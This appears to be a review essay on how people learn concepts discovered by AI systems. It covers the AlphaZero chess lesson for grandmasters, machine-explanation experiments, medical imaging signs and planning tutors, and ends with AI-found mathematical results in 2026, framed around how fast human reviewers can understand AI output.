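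Researchers can also choose the training examples by calculation. Patil, Zhu, Kopeć and Love (2014), in *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, started from evidence that people classify a new item by recalling a few examples. If one of those is an odd case near the border between two categories, it can lead to a wrong answer. Patil and colleagues used a program to search for the training set that would give the best results for a simulated learner, first with a limited memory and then with an unlimited one. The sets it chose had fewer ambiguous cases than real life. People did best on new items after studying the set designed for the limited memory.

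This is encouraging for concept transfer, because a computer can search through many more sets of examples than a teacher can. But simple laboratory categories have known right answers, and the method needs a reasonable model of the learner's memory. Leaving out ambiguous cases may also be wrong for reviewers, who have to notice when an idea stops working. They would probably need clear examples at first and borderline ones later, which takes more time.

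Better teaching can also help people remember what they learn for longer. In *Using a Randomized Experiment to Compare Mastery Learning Thresholds*, students who had to reach a higher level before moving on were less likely to forget the material, although the advantage shrank over time. A reviewer who stops studying at the first sign of competence may later need the time saved for revision.

An AI tutor could in principle choose examples, give feedback and adjust the difficulty for each learner. But an AI system that helps on request can also do work that the learner would have learned from. This may be one reason why the software developers who used AI to learn a new programming library came to understand it less well. A company that wants its reviewers to learn from an AI tutor would be wise to test them afterwards without it.

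Koedinger and colleagues studied students learning school and college material that their teachers already understood. When an AI system has just found a concept, someone first has to work out what it is and which examples show it.

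## Teaching grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program AlphaZero for chess ideas that people lacked, then used examples of those ideas to teach four of the world's best players. Their 2023 preprint has further details.

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and its search uses those suggestions to explore lines of play many moves deep.

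### Finding an idea that nobody has named

As the network processes a position, each layer produces a list of numbers. Schut and colleagues focused on two late layers that produce 16,384 numbers each. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a list of 16,384 weights. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. In 2022, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had already shown that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from the network's activity.

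For a human concept, researchers can collect positions that show it and look for a direction that gives them high scores. This doesn't work for an idea that nobody has named, so Schut and colleagues compared lines that AlphaZero chose with lines it considered and turned down. For each candidate concept, they solved this problem:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

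Here v is the list of weights, z⁺ₜ is the network's list of numbers after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is the corresponding list for the rejected line. The condition requires the chosen line to score at least as high as the rejected one at every step. Minimising the total size of the weights pushes most of them to zero, so the direction depends on few of the network's numbers. The problem is convex, so any solution that no small change can improve is also the best one overall, and computers can find it reliably.

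Suppose the network produces only three numbers, which are 2, 5 and 1 for the chosen line and 2, 1 and 4 for the rejected one. The first number is the same for both lines, so it doesn't distinguish them. Weighting the second number is enough to separate them by 5 to 1, so the other two weights can be zero.

Many directions can satisfy a single comparison, so Schut and colleagues added rejected lines that branch off from the chosen line at later moves. Sometimes AlphaZero chooses a line because it avoids something, such as losing a piece, in which case the inequality is reversed. They ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since the choice between them was probably arbitrary.

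They applied this method to positions from AlphaZero's games in which the program and a version 75 Elo points weaker preferred different moves. AlphaZero probably learned the ideas that explain these differences late in its training.

### Filtering the candidates

Many of the directions represented familiar ideas or fitted only one position. To remove these, Schut and colleagues first tested whether another AI system could learn each concept from examples. For each direction, they looked for other positions that satisfied the same conditions, which they called prototypes, and chose an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student. The student had to understand chess but not the concept, so they took the latest version that chose the same best move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. This requirement eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

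They then trained the student to imitate the fully trained AlphaZero on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. Any lesson from a stronger player might help, so they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the student reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play.

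Schut and colleagues also filtered for novelty. They fed the network positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games and counted how many independent directions each set produced. AlphaZero's games produced more in both layers, with 8,269 against 7,857 in one and 6,771 against 6,544 in the other. The researchers kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's directions than from the same number of human ones. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 18 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

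The novelty filter is rough because it compares games rather than what players know. Every grandmaster knows about queen sacrifices, but few games contain a good example. Schut and colleagues accept that what counts as new to people is partly subjective, and that a new concept may combine older ideas in an unfamiliar way.

### The lesson and the test

All four players were in the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players and had held a world title. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, an article on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Schut and colleagues do not say which player got which score.

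The experiment covered 13 concepts. Each player worked on three or four of them, and no two players had the same set. In the first phase, players saw four puzzles for each concept, chose a move in each and wrote down their reasoning. In the second, they studied the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they solved four new puzzles for each concept as a test.

Schut and colleagues did not tell the players which puzzles belonged together or describe the concepts in words. The players had to work out the ideas from the examples, as chess students often do when a coach sets them puzzles on a theme. Leaving out verbal explanations avoided the risk of teaching a wrong one.

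The preprint gives the scores as percentages, and the journal version adds the number of puzzles solved.

| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The fourth player's last score is slightly uncertain. The preprint gives 44%, which implies 7 of 16 puzzles, and the journal version's gain of 6 percentage points also fits 16 puzzles but not 15. The difference hardly affects the total.

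### How far to trust the gain

All four players improved, but the numbers are small. The first player accounts for five of the eleven extra puzzles solved. The other three together went from solving 13 of 40 to 19 of 39, a gain that chance could plausibly produce.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error, a measure of how far the average is likely to be off by chance, looks too small. Players improved on eight concepts, did the same on three and got worse on two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. Even if the gains were spread as evenly as those figures allow, the standard error would be about 0.32. With that standard error, the true average gain could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles out of four. The improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

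Schut and colleagues randomly assigned the puzzles to the first phase or the test, so neither set was harder by design. But with only four puzzles per concept in each, one set could easily have been harder by chance. They could have reduced this problem by giving two players the same concepts with the two sets swapped.

The lack of a control group is a more serious weakness. After an hour with AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster might have learned only that the right answer in this experiment was often a strange move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that players at this level routinely look for unusual ideas and so are harder to influence in this way. That is reasonable, but a control group would have been stronger evidence. They did have a control for the machine student, which they also trained on random positions. The human equivalent would be to show some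 players AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles and then give them the same test. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) included controls in an experiment that taught people simple chess tactics, with one group receiving placebo explanations and another receiving none.

Schut and colleagues did not retest the players after a delay, so nobody knows whether they remembered the concepts a month later. They also did not check whether the players used the concepts in real games, where nobody tells them that a position contains a hidden idea.

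The score measures agreement with AlphaZero, which is a reasonable standard in chess because AlphaZero is much stronger than any person. Agreement would be a poor standard for a reviewer who has to notice when an AI system's plan is bad, because someone who had learned only to predict the system's choices would approve its mistakes too.

Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and say that drawing statistical conclusions would take a larger study, which nobody seems to have published. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (May 2026) still uses the AlphaZero study as its example of people learning from a superhuman model. Other researchers could repeat the lesson with a control group, since Schut and colleagues published the puzzles, but they could not reanalyse the original answers, which were withheld to protect the players' privacy.

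### Provoking a pawn

One concept that a player partly learned shows how subtle the ideas were. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural move that brings out a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero moved it to g5 instead. Black attacks the bishop by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had chosen. White's only apparent gain is that Black's pawn is one square further forward.

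That pawn determines whether White can give up the queen a few moves later. In AlphaZero's line, Black castles, the players exchange knights, and White's queen captures a pawn in the centre. Black then moves a knight out of the way so that a bishop attacks the queen. White ignores the threat and takes the knight. Black takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. White has given up a queen, which players usually count as nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six.

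With the pawn on h6, Black's king is exposed enough that White stands better, but White would be losing if the pawn were still on h7. Grandmasters know that provoking a pawn move can create a weakness, and they know about queen sacrifices. The new part was seeing that this weakness justified this sacrifice.

In another puzzle for the same concept, White prepares to sacrifice a pawn near its own king, an unusual risk that gains space. The grandmaster called the pawn's advance "not natural". Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals, often while improving where one's own pieces stand. They say it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common. They also mapped how the concept related to known ones and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. These links fit the examples but don't define the concept.

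The player solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two afterwards. The player may have grasped something nobody has managed to put into words, or may have become more willing to consider risky moves. Two more correct solutions are too few to tell.

According to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, another explanation is that strong players often know the idea but miss a critical move in the calculation. The bishop move also has a simpler purpose. If White plays the bishop to e3 at once, Black can exchange knights and prepare a strong pawn advance on the other side of the king, and having the pawn on h6 makes that advance weaker. A player could therefore choose AlphaZero's move without seeing the queen sacrifice. The article adds that weighing ideas against one another is often harder than finding them.

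Schut and colleagues report in their preprint that players sometimes named AlphaZero's move and then chose another. These players had thought of the move but misjudged its value. A count of correct answers doesn't distinguish them from players who never considered the move. Someone who overlooks a move needs to learn to recognise the pattern, while someone who rejects it needs to see why it works, probably by following the consequences further.

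### Space over material

The preprint also describes a concept on which the player did not improve. In the positions for this concept, AlphaZero preferred space to material. Material is the total value of a player's pieces, and space is the territory in which the pieces can move freely. According to the journal version, AlphaZero generally puts less emphasis on material than people do.

Chess players have long given up pawns for freedom of movement, so the idea would be familiar to a grandmaster. It is harder to judge how much space makes up for a lost pawn in a given position. Four examples in which the sacrifice works may not be enough to teach that, because the player also needs to see similar positions where it fails. The prototypes did not include such failures because Schut and colleagues deliberately chose positions in which the concept motivated AlphaZero's plan. This may be why the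 lesson failed, but with so few puzzles, it could also have been chance.

### What the study says about speed

Schut and colleagues asked each player to spend about two hours on the first set of puzzles, one hour studying AlphaZero's solutions and two hours on the test. With three or four concepts per player, this comes to 15 to 20 minutes of study per concept. Players may also learn from attempting the puzzles before seeing the solutions, and including that time brings the total to 45 to 60 minutes per concept.

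The players' hour of study is very short compared with the thousands of hours it takes to become a master, but it doesn't measure how long a concept takes to teach. They stopped when the hour was up, not when they reached a set level, and on average they still missed more than half of the new puzzles.

We can estimate how much study the players would have needed to reach 80% correct by using the log-odds scale that Koedinger and colleagues used for schoolwork. Going from 25% to 47% correct is a gain of about 1.0 on that scale, and going from 25% to 80% is a gain of about 2.5, so if progress were steady, the players would have needed two and a half times as much study. But there were so few puzzles that the true gain could have been as small as 4 percentage points or as large as 40. The multiplier could then be anywhere from about 1.5 to 12, or roughly 20 minutes to four hours of study per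 concept. Even this range assumes that the whole gain came from learning the concepts and that four examples contain everything a player needs to know.

The learners were also among the best chess players in the world. They had spent many years learning chess patterns, and according to template theory they could have fitted much of each new position into a structure they already knew. The experiment therefore measures how quickly elite players can add a little to what they know. An ordinary master might learn more slowly or need a different method. Schut and colleagues chose elite players because they suspected that only experts at the frontier could learn these concepts, and they say that other groups may need more than examples.

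The filters probably made the concepts easier to teach than AlphaZero's other ideas, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that a neural network had already learned from examples. The other ideas may be further from human thinking. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different chess network, which plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65% in the deeper layers that contribute most to its strength. Schut and colleagues took their concepts from late layers of AlphaZero, where human concepts may also be harder to detect, although the two networks are built differently.

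The network that Lomasov and colleagues studied also played far worse when the pieces started in a shuffled order. Its rating fell from 2750 to nearly amateur level. They point out that Schut and colleagues analysed only standard chess positions, so even a grandmaster who has thoroughly learned one of AlphaZero's concepts may not know how far it applies beyond them.

The 15 to 20 minutes also don't include preparing the lesson. Researchers had to extract the candidate concepts, filter out more than 98% of them and find suitable puzzles. Computers did much of this, and the method could be reused, but it required full access to AlphaZero's network and search, as well as positions where a much stronger player could supply the right answer.

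Better teaching might help players learn more in the same time. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero, which would show them why those moves fail. A fixed solution can't do this for every move a player might consider. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) goes further and proposes a model that gives examples of a superhuman chess concept, quizzes the learner to find gaps in their understanding, and then tests whether they can identify the concept in new positions. If researchers recorded how long each learner took to reach a set accuracy, and included positions in which the concept leads to a bad move, they could measure the teaching time that the AlphaZero study left unknown.

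## Other experiments in which people learned from machines

The AlphaZero lesson had four learners and no control group, so it can't show how much they gained from the teaching itself. Other researchers have taught ideas found by machines to larger groups, and often compared them with a group that studied alone. Most of these learners were beginners, and the ideas were far simpler than AlphaZero's.

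### Michie's standard for a machine teacher

In 1988 the artificial intelligence researcher Donald Michie proposed three standards for programs that learn from data. A program meets the weak standard if its predictions improve as it sees more data. To meet the strong standard, it must also write down what it has learned as explicit rules. To meet the ultra-strong standard, it must also teach those rules to people, and they must do better than people who only studied the data.

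The ultra-strong standard is a strict test of human uplift because it compares what people can do after the machine teaches them with what they could have learned without it. A chess program that beats everyone but doesn't teach its opponents anything meets only the weak standard.

The first demonstration came 30 years later, in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* by Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018). Their program, Metagol, turns examples into short logical rules. The researchers invented a branch of chemistry and asked students to work out which pairs of substances counted as "exothermic". The hidden rule had the same structure as the grandparent relation, in which two parent links join one person to another and each link can be a mother or a father. In the chemistry version, two kinds of link between substances replaced mothers and fathers.

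The learners were 43 cognitive science students who had studied logic programming. Of these, 22 first looked at examples and tried to find the rule themselves. Thirteen wrote down an answer, and only one got it right. Excluding that student, the group averaged 1.76 out of 7 on a comprehension test. After reading Metagol's rules, they averaged 5.24 on an equivalent test. The other 21 students went straight to the rules and averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different. The session took about 20 minutes.

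This shows that people can follow a short rule that they could not find on their own. It is weaker evidence that they can learn a new concept, because all the students already knew what a grandparent is. They may also have been able to look at the rules while answering. In a companion experiment, Muggleton and colleagues repeated the rules on the page with the first question.

In the companion experiment, 78 students received rules for family relations, and in some versions meaningless labels replaced words such as "mother". Students who could say what a rule meant did better on questions about it. For "ancestor", a rule that refers to itself, the 32 students who named the relation correctly averaged 5.75 out of 7, and the 39 who named it wrongly averaged 3.08. Someone who recognises a rule as a familiar unit probably doesn't have to trace its steps each time, as the chunking theory predicts.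 Muggleton and colleagues point out that the cause could also run the other way, with students who were good at the questions finding it easier to name the rule.

### Explanations that made people worse

Machine explanations can also do harm. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues first tried to teach people noughts and crosses, with no consistent effect. Most adults already played well, and the explanations overwhelmed a group of middle-school pupils. The researchers then disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which players take turns to claim nine territories on three islands and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource.

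A program learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. The two-move rule is to create two threats at once while the opponent has none, since the opponent can block only one. The three-move rule is to make one threat that the opponent must block, leaving a position where the two-move rule applies.

Ai and colleagues recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants answered 15 questions, practised on nine positions, and then answered 15 more. Everyone found out which moves in the practice positions were right, and half also got words and pictures explaining why. The researchers analysed the 58 people whose scores on the first 15 questions were close to average, 29 in each group.

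The explanations made no difference to one-move wins. On two-move wins, people who had read them did better than people who had practised alone, but on three-move wins their scores fell after the lesson. The two-move and three-move results are both unlikely to be due to chance.

Ai and colleagues explain this with a "cognitive window". An explanation helps only if the learner can take in the rule and if applying it takes less mental effort than solving the problem from scratch. The one-move rule fails on effort, because it only tells the player to make the winning move. The three-move rule fails because it is too complicated to learn in a short lesson. To measure complexity, they counted how many strategies of a given length someone could write:

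number of possible strategies = m^n × p^((1 + j) × n)

Here n is the number of rules in the strategy, m is the number of patterns a rule can follow, p is the number of basic notions it can use, and j is the most conditions a rule can have. In the Island Game, m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2, so every extra rule multiplies the number of possible strategies by 4 × 2³, or 32. There are 1,024 strategies with two rules, about a million with four and about 34 billion with seven, the length of the three-move strategy. Ai and colleagues estimated the limit from what people could write about how they played, and put it at about two rules for the online participants and four for a small group of university students.

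The count of 34 billion strategies is best read as a measure of difficulty, since nobody literally searches through that many. The limits are also rough, because Ai and colleagues estimated them from the same experiments they used to test the theory. But their explanation of the harm is plausible. People who learned only part of the three-move rule may have given up a better method of their own. A reviewer who gets a quick briefing on a complicated AI plan could likewise judge it less well than a reviewer who gets none.

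### Explanations written by language models

Researchers wrote the templates for the Island Game's explanations by hand, which takes expert work for every new subject. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to automate this step in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*. They wanted to teach people how to choose the most informative test when looking for a fault.

Participants saw an electrical circuit with one faulty gate and chose a point at which to add power. If the bulb came on, the fault lay before that point. The best first test divides the possible faults in half, and a test that puts a share p of them on one side yields

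information = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

With eight suspect gates, a test that splits them four and four yields 1 bit of information, the most possible, while one that splits them one and seven yields 0.54 bits. Participants scored higher when they chose more informative tests.

A logic program first learned the strategy as rules. Language models then turned the rules into English, and other language models graded the results. The graders scored these explanations higher than the older hand-written kind. The researchers chose the final versions from the top quarter and rejected some high-scoring explanations that ignored the circuit's structure.

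Of the 144 participants in the analysis, 40 practised with feedback only, 62 also read the explanations from the language models, and 42 instead read short explanations by experts. All then took tests on circuits, on water pipes with a blockage and on finding a number in an ordered list. The same strategy works well on all three. The groups did not differ significantly on any test.

Ai and colleagues also ran an analysis they had not planned in advance, on the 56 people who did best on their first test item. Among them, those who had read the expert explanations beat both other groups on circuits by about one standard deviation, a large gap. Those who had read explanations from language models did no better than those who had only practised. Ai and colleagues think this was because the experts stated the main decision rule briefly, while the language models wrote much more.

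The study had 56 people in three groups, so the advantage of the expert explanations could easily shrink in a larger one. The language models date from early 2025, and the graders were instructed to reward depth and detail, so better models with different instructions might do well. Still, the AI graders' scores did not predict what people learned, which is a good reason to test explanations on learners.

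### A strategy passed down through five generations

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025), tested whether people keep an idea after the machine that found it is gone. The 1,155 paid participants played a game on networks of 12 linked nodes. A player makes ten moves along the links, each of which changes the score by between -50 and +400 points, and can see only the links that lead out of the current node.

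Most people take the best link they can see, which earns at most 2,000 points from ten links worth 200 each. The links worth 400 are in a part of the network that a player can reach only by taking at least three losses. Three losses of 50 followed by seven gains of 400 come to 2,650 points. A small neural network learned this by trial and error in about five minutes of training, after first settling on the same short-sighted strategy as most people.

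Brinkmann and colleagues arranged the players in 30 populations, each with five generations of eight. In 15 populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines, and all other players were human. Each player in a later generation saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and picked one to learn from. The learner watched that player solve four networks, copied each solution and then tried the same network alone. The learner then solved four new networks, and Brinkmann and colleagues recorded the solutions for the next generation. Players knew that some of their predecessors might be machines, but not which ones.

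None of the 195 people in the first generation found the strategy of taking early losses. In the all-human populations, only one of 600 people found it, and four others learned it from that person. In the populations that began with machines, 90% of the second generation chose a machine to learn from, and the strategy spread to people in all 15 populations. Nine of them kept it through every later generation, and six lost it.

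Many of these players understood what they were doing. Between 30% and 50% of each later generation wrote that they were accepting losses on purpose, although they knew nobody would pass on their notes. Every network was new to them, so they couldn't have succeeded by memorising a route.

Nine out of 15 populations kept the strategy, but this may overstate how many people learned it, because a population counted if its best player scored above 2,000 in each generation, even if the others missed the strategy. The populations that began with machines were ahead of the others by about 405 points in the second generation and 229 in the fifth. These estimates are uncertain, so the drop could be chance, but we would also expect it if some of the knowledge was lost each time people passed it on.

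A group can keep an idea that most of its members fail to learn. If each of eight learners has a 40% chance of grasping it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.6⁸, or less than 2%. The populations in the experiment lost the strategy more often than this suggests, perhaps because some players had nobody who knew it among the five they could choose from. For reviewers, this is a good reason to teach a new idea to several people at once.

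Half the participants finished the study, including the instructions and the test, in less than 14 minutes. This is a short time to learn something that hardly anyone finds alone. However, the later generations were different people, so the experiment shows whether an idea can pass from person to person, but not how long one person remembers it.

### Which discoveries people can take up

Brinkmann and colleagues propose that people will lastingly adopt a machine's discovery only if it is too hard for them to find on their own, easy enough to learn and pass on, and visibly better than what they already do.

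They designed their game to meet all three conditions. In pilot experiments, players found the simpler strategies without help, while strategies that needed long, exact sequences of moves were too hard to learn and pass on. The final version was between these extremes. The experiment therefore shows that some discoveries meet the conditions, but it gives little evidence of how many real ones do.

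A computer simulation by the same team had similar results. The simulated people gained lastingly from machines only if a strategy was hard for them to find and only moderately hard to pass on. The gain disappeared when learners chose a teacher at random instead of the one with the best score. This is a problem for reviewers, who often have to judge a plan before anyone knows whether it will work, whereas the game showed a score within seconds.

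Brinkmann and colleagues also describe discoveries that people can use but not learn. Their example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which has not yet given biologists new intuitions about how proteins fold. In such cases people may come to depend on the machine. But it is hard to know whether people can't learn a discovery or whether nobody has yet worked out how to teach it.

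Professional Go players have learned from a machine outside the laboratory. In Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), *AI Finds A Way*, David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, describes how its successor AlphaGo Zero learned the corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years. It then dropped some of them in favour of its own, which professionals now study and play. Go meets the condition of a visible advantage unusually well, because a player who adopts a better sequence wins more games. However, this is one developer's observation, and nobody counted the hours that the professionals spent on the new sequences.

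### Signs in medical images

Some experiments come closer to professional review because the learners had to judge real cases. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) studied pigmented actinic keratoses, patches caused by sun damage that people often misidentify. They trained a neural network to sort photographs into seven kinds of skin lesion, then highlighted the parts of each image that most affected its answer. For actinic keratoses, the network gave more weight to the skin around the lesion than it did for other kinds.

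This makes medical sense, because the sunlight that causes these lesions also damages the skin nearby. Tschandl and colleagues suspected that people miss the clue because they look only at the lesion. When they taught 189 medical students to check the surrounding skin for sun damage, the share of these lesions the students diagnosed correctly rose from 32.5% to 47.3%.

The same paper allows a rough comparison between learning from an AI system and using one. In a separate experiment, the participants, most of them doctors, could see the probability that the network gave each diagnosis. Their accuracy on actinic keratoses rose by 31.5 percentage points, about twice the students' gain of 14.8. But when Tschandl and colleagues deliberately gave them wrong probabilities, even the experts did worse than they had unaided. A student who has learned to look for sun damage can do so without the network,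 and might sometimes notice when it is wrong.

The network showed researchers where to look, and dermatologists who already knew that the sun causes these lesions worked out why the place mattered. Without that knowledge, they might have had a highlighted area but no idea what to teach.

That is closer to the situation with photographs of the retina, the back of the eye. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes a model trained on 84,743 photographs to predict whether a patient is male or female. Given one photograph from a male patient and one from a female patient, it would correctly tell which was which about 93% of the time. Clinicians knew of no feature that would let them do the same, and *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites evidence that ophthalmologists do no better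 than chance.

Ophthalmologists are therefore unusually good subjects for concept transfer. They start with no skill at the task, so anything they can do after a lesson must come from the lesson. Knowing what to teach them is harder. One clue is that the model's accuracy was 85.4% on healthy eyes but 69.4% on eyes with disease in the fovea, the small area that gives the sharpest vision. Some of the difference between the sexes probably lies there, but an ophthalmologist would need a much more specific sign. In 2020, researchers were already looking for signs that people could use. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) responded to an attempt by Yamashita and colleagues to identify them.

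### Tutors that teach people how to plan

In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people’s planning strategies*, Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022) taught people how to think before making a choice. This is closer to what a reviewer of plans does than learning what to look at, as the medical students did.

In their game, the player moves a spider through a web in three steps, and each place on the web adds or subtracts up to $4 at the first step, $8 at the second and $48 at the third. The amounts are hidden, but the player can click on any place and pay $1 to see its amount, so the clicks show how the player is planning.

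A program worked out the best way to plan, which is to look at the ends of the paths first. If one of them is worth $48, the player should go straight there without checking anything else. For each click that a player could make, the program calculated the average result of making that click and then planning perfectly. It then compared this with the best click available:

loss = value of the best click − value of the click the player made

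After a poor click, the tutor made the player wait and highlighted the clicks that would have been better.

About 150 people took part in the first experiment, which ended with a test without feedback. On a scale where 0 means choosing paths at random and 100 means planning perfectly, people who had used the tutor averaged 94.4, compared with 77.0 for those who had practised without feedback and 73.5 for those whom the program had told only which move they should have made. People who had used the tutor began by checking an end point in 97.7% of the test rounds, compared with 66.1% for those who had practised without feedback, and this habit accounted for the whole gain in their scores.

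Callaway and colleagues then tested whether the habit carried over to a harder game about planning flights, with five steps instead of three and more expensive clicks. People who had trained with the tutor scored 74.6, and those who had practised without feedback scored 57.5. In another experiment, people played the harder game 24 hours after training. Those who had trained with the tutor scored 81.2, still well ahead of the other groups.

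*A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies* describes a tutor experiment with the same three-step game in which participants practised for only 10 rounds. But the lesson was easy, because Callaway and colleagues mostly taught people to do consistently what many of them already did. People who had practised without feedback started at the end points two-thirds of the time, whereas almost nobody in the generations experiment found the strategy of early losses.

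### How the lessons compare

The table compares these experiments with the lesson for grandmasters. Most of them did not time the teaching separately, so the third column gives the size of the lesson and any known times.

| Study | Learners | Lesson | Result on new cases | Test after a delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muggleton and colleagues | 43 students with a background in logic | One short set of rules, in a session of about 20 minutes | 1.8 out of 7 from examples alone, 5.2 after reading the rules | None reported |
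| Ai and colleagues, Island Game | 58 online participants | Nine practice positions with explanations | Better on two-move wins, worse on three-move wins | None reported |
| Ai and colleagues, circuits | 144 online participants | Three short lessons | No significant difference from practice alone | None reported |
| Brinkmann and colleagues | 1,155 online participants | Four demonstrations, in a study of about 14 minutes | About 405 points ahead of all-human populations | None for the same person |
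| Tschandl and colleagues | 189 medical students | One visual sign | 32.5% correct before, 47.3% after | None reported |
| Callaway and colleagues | About 150 people in the first experiment | A short block of practice with a tutor | 94 out of 100, compared with 77 for practice alone | After 24 hours, still ahead |
| Schut and colleagues | Four grandmasters | 15 to 20 minutes of study per concept | 25% correct before, 47% after | None reported |

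These lessons lasted minutes, yet most helped. This is good evidence that teaching a single idea can take far less time than finding it, even when the learners have no background in the subject. But none of these figures is the time needed to teach an idea fully, because nobody kept teaching until the learners reached a set level. Except for the planning tutor's pupils, the learners still made many mistakes. The students who read Metagol's rules got about a quarter of the questions wrong, and the medical students missed more than half of the lesions they had just been taught to recognise.

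There is also very little evidence about retention. A one-day delay is short for a reviewer, who might learn an idea in March and need it in September.

The experiments don't show that experts learn faster than beginners either. The grandmasters gained about as much as the medical students, but on much harder concepts. In the circuits experiment, only people who started well seemed to benefit from the expert explanations, which suggests that prior ability helps people use a short explanation. A professional reviewer would probably have that advantage in their own field.

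### From one rule to many

A teacher could state each of the successful lessons in a sentence. Players had to accept losses early, students had to look at the skin around the lesion, and planners had to check the end points first. Most of these lessons also corrected a habit, such as avoiding losses or staring at the lesion. A person can change a habit in minutes because there is almost nothing new to memorize, but a proof or a research plan may depend on a dozen new ideas that build on one another.

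The Island Game suggests that difficulty can rise quickly when ideas build on one another. The three-move rule adds only one stage to the two-move rule, but that was enough to make explanation harmful rather than helpful.

Small gaps in understanding also add up. Suppose a plan depends on ten new ideas, and a reviewer who misunderstands any of them will misjudge the plan. To have an 80% chance of understanding all ten, the reviewer must be right about each one 97.8% of the time, because 0.978¹⁰ is about 0.8. On the straight line that Koedinger and colleagues fitted to schoolwork, a typical student would need about 35 practice attempts per skill to reach that accuracy, compared with eight to reach 80%. Ten connected ideas could therefore take about four times as much practice as ten separate ones that each need only 80% accuracy. This assumes that mistakes are independent. In practice, a reviewer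 can go back and check a step, and may notice a mistake about one idea when the next makes no sense.

Connected ideas can also make each other easier to learn. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, taught people with no programming background to sort objects by weight using a balance scale. An efficient method, merge sort, is to sort small groups and then merge them into larger ones. Some participants learned to merge two sorted groups before they learned to sort, and others learned to sort first.

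People who learned to merge before learning to sort understood sorting better, and some rediscovered how to divide the problem into smaller parts. Those who also saw explanations of the machine's rules adapted their methods and performed better still. Ai and colleagues suggest that once people know how to merge (a chunk, in the terms of chunking theory), they have fewer possible ways of sorting to consider.

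So the time reviewers need to learn ten connected ideas depends heavily on the order in which they meet them. But computer scientists have understood merge sort for decades, so the researchers knew its parts and which should come first. With a new AI result, there may be nobody yet who knows the parts or the best order to learn them in.

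## How long mathematicians take to understand AI-found results

AI systems have solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics since the summer of 2026, and mathematicians are now trying to learn the ideas in the proofs. These learners are experts, and many of the ideas build on one another over dozens of pages, whereas most of the experiments taught one-sentence lessons. But nobody designed this as a study, so there is no control group, and hardly any of the mathematicians have recorded how many hours they spent.

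### How fast the results arrive

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists the problems posed by Paul Erdős. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, about five or six a month. Some had older solutions that people had overlooked.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 719 manuscripts on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 major open problems, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%, using about three hours of ordinary computing per result. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples. This matters for learning because a counterexample is often a single object that a mathematician can examine directly, while understanding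 a general proof requires following an argument.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. One of them was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved on 20 November with the company's internal Claude models.

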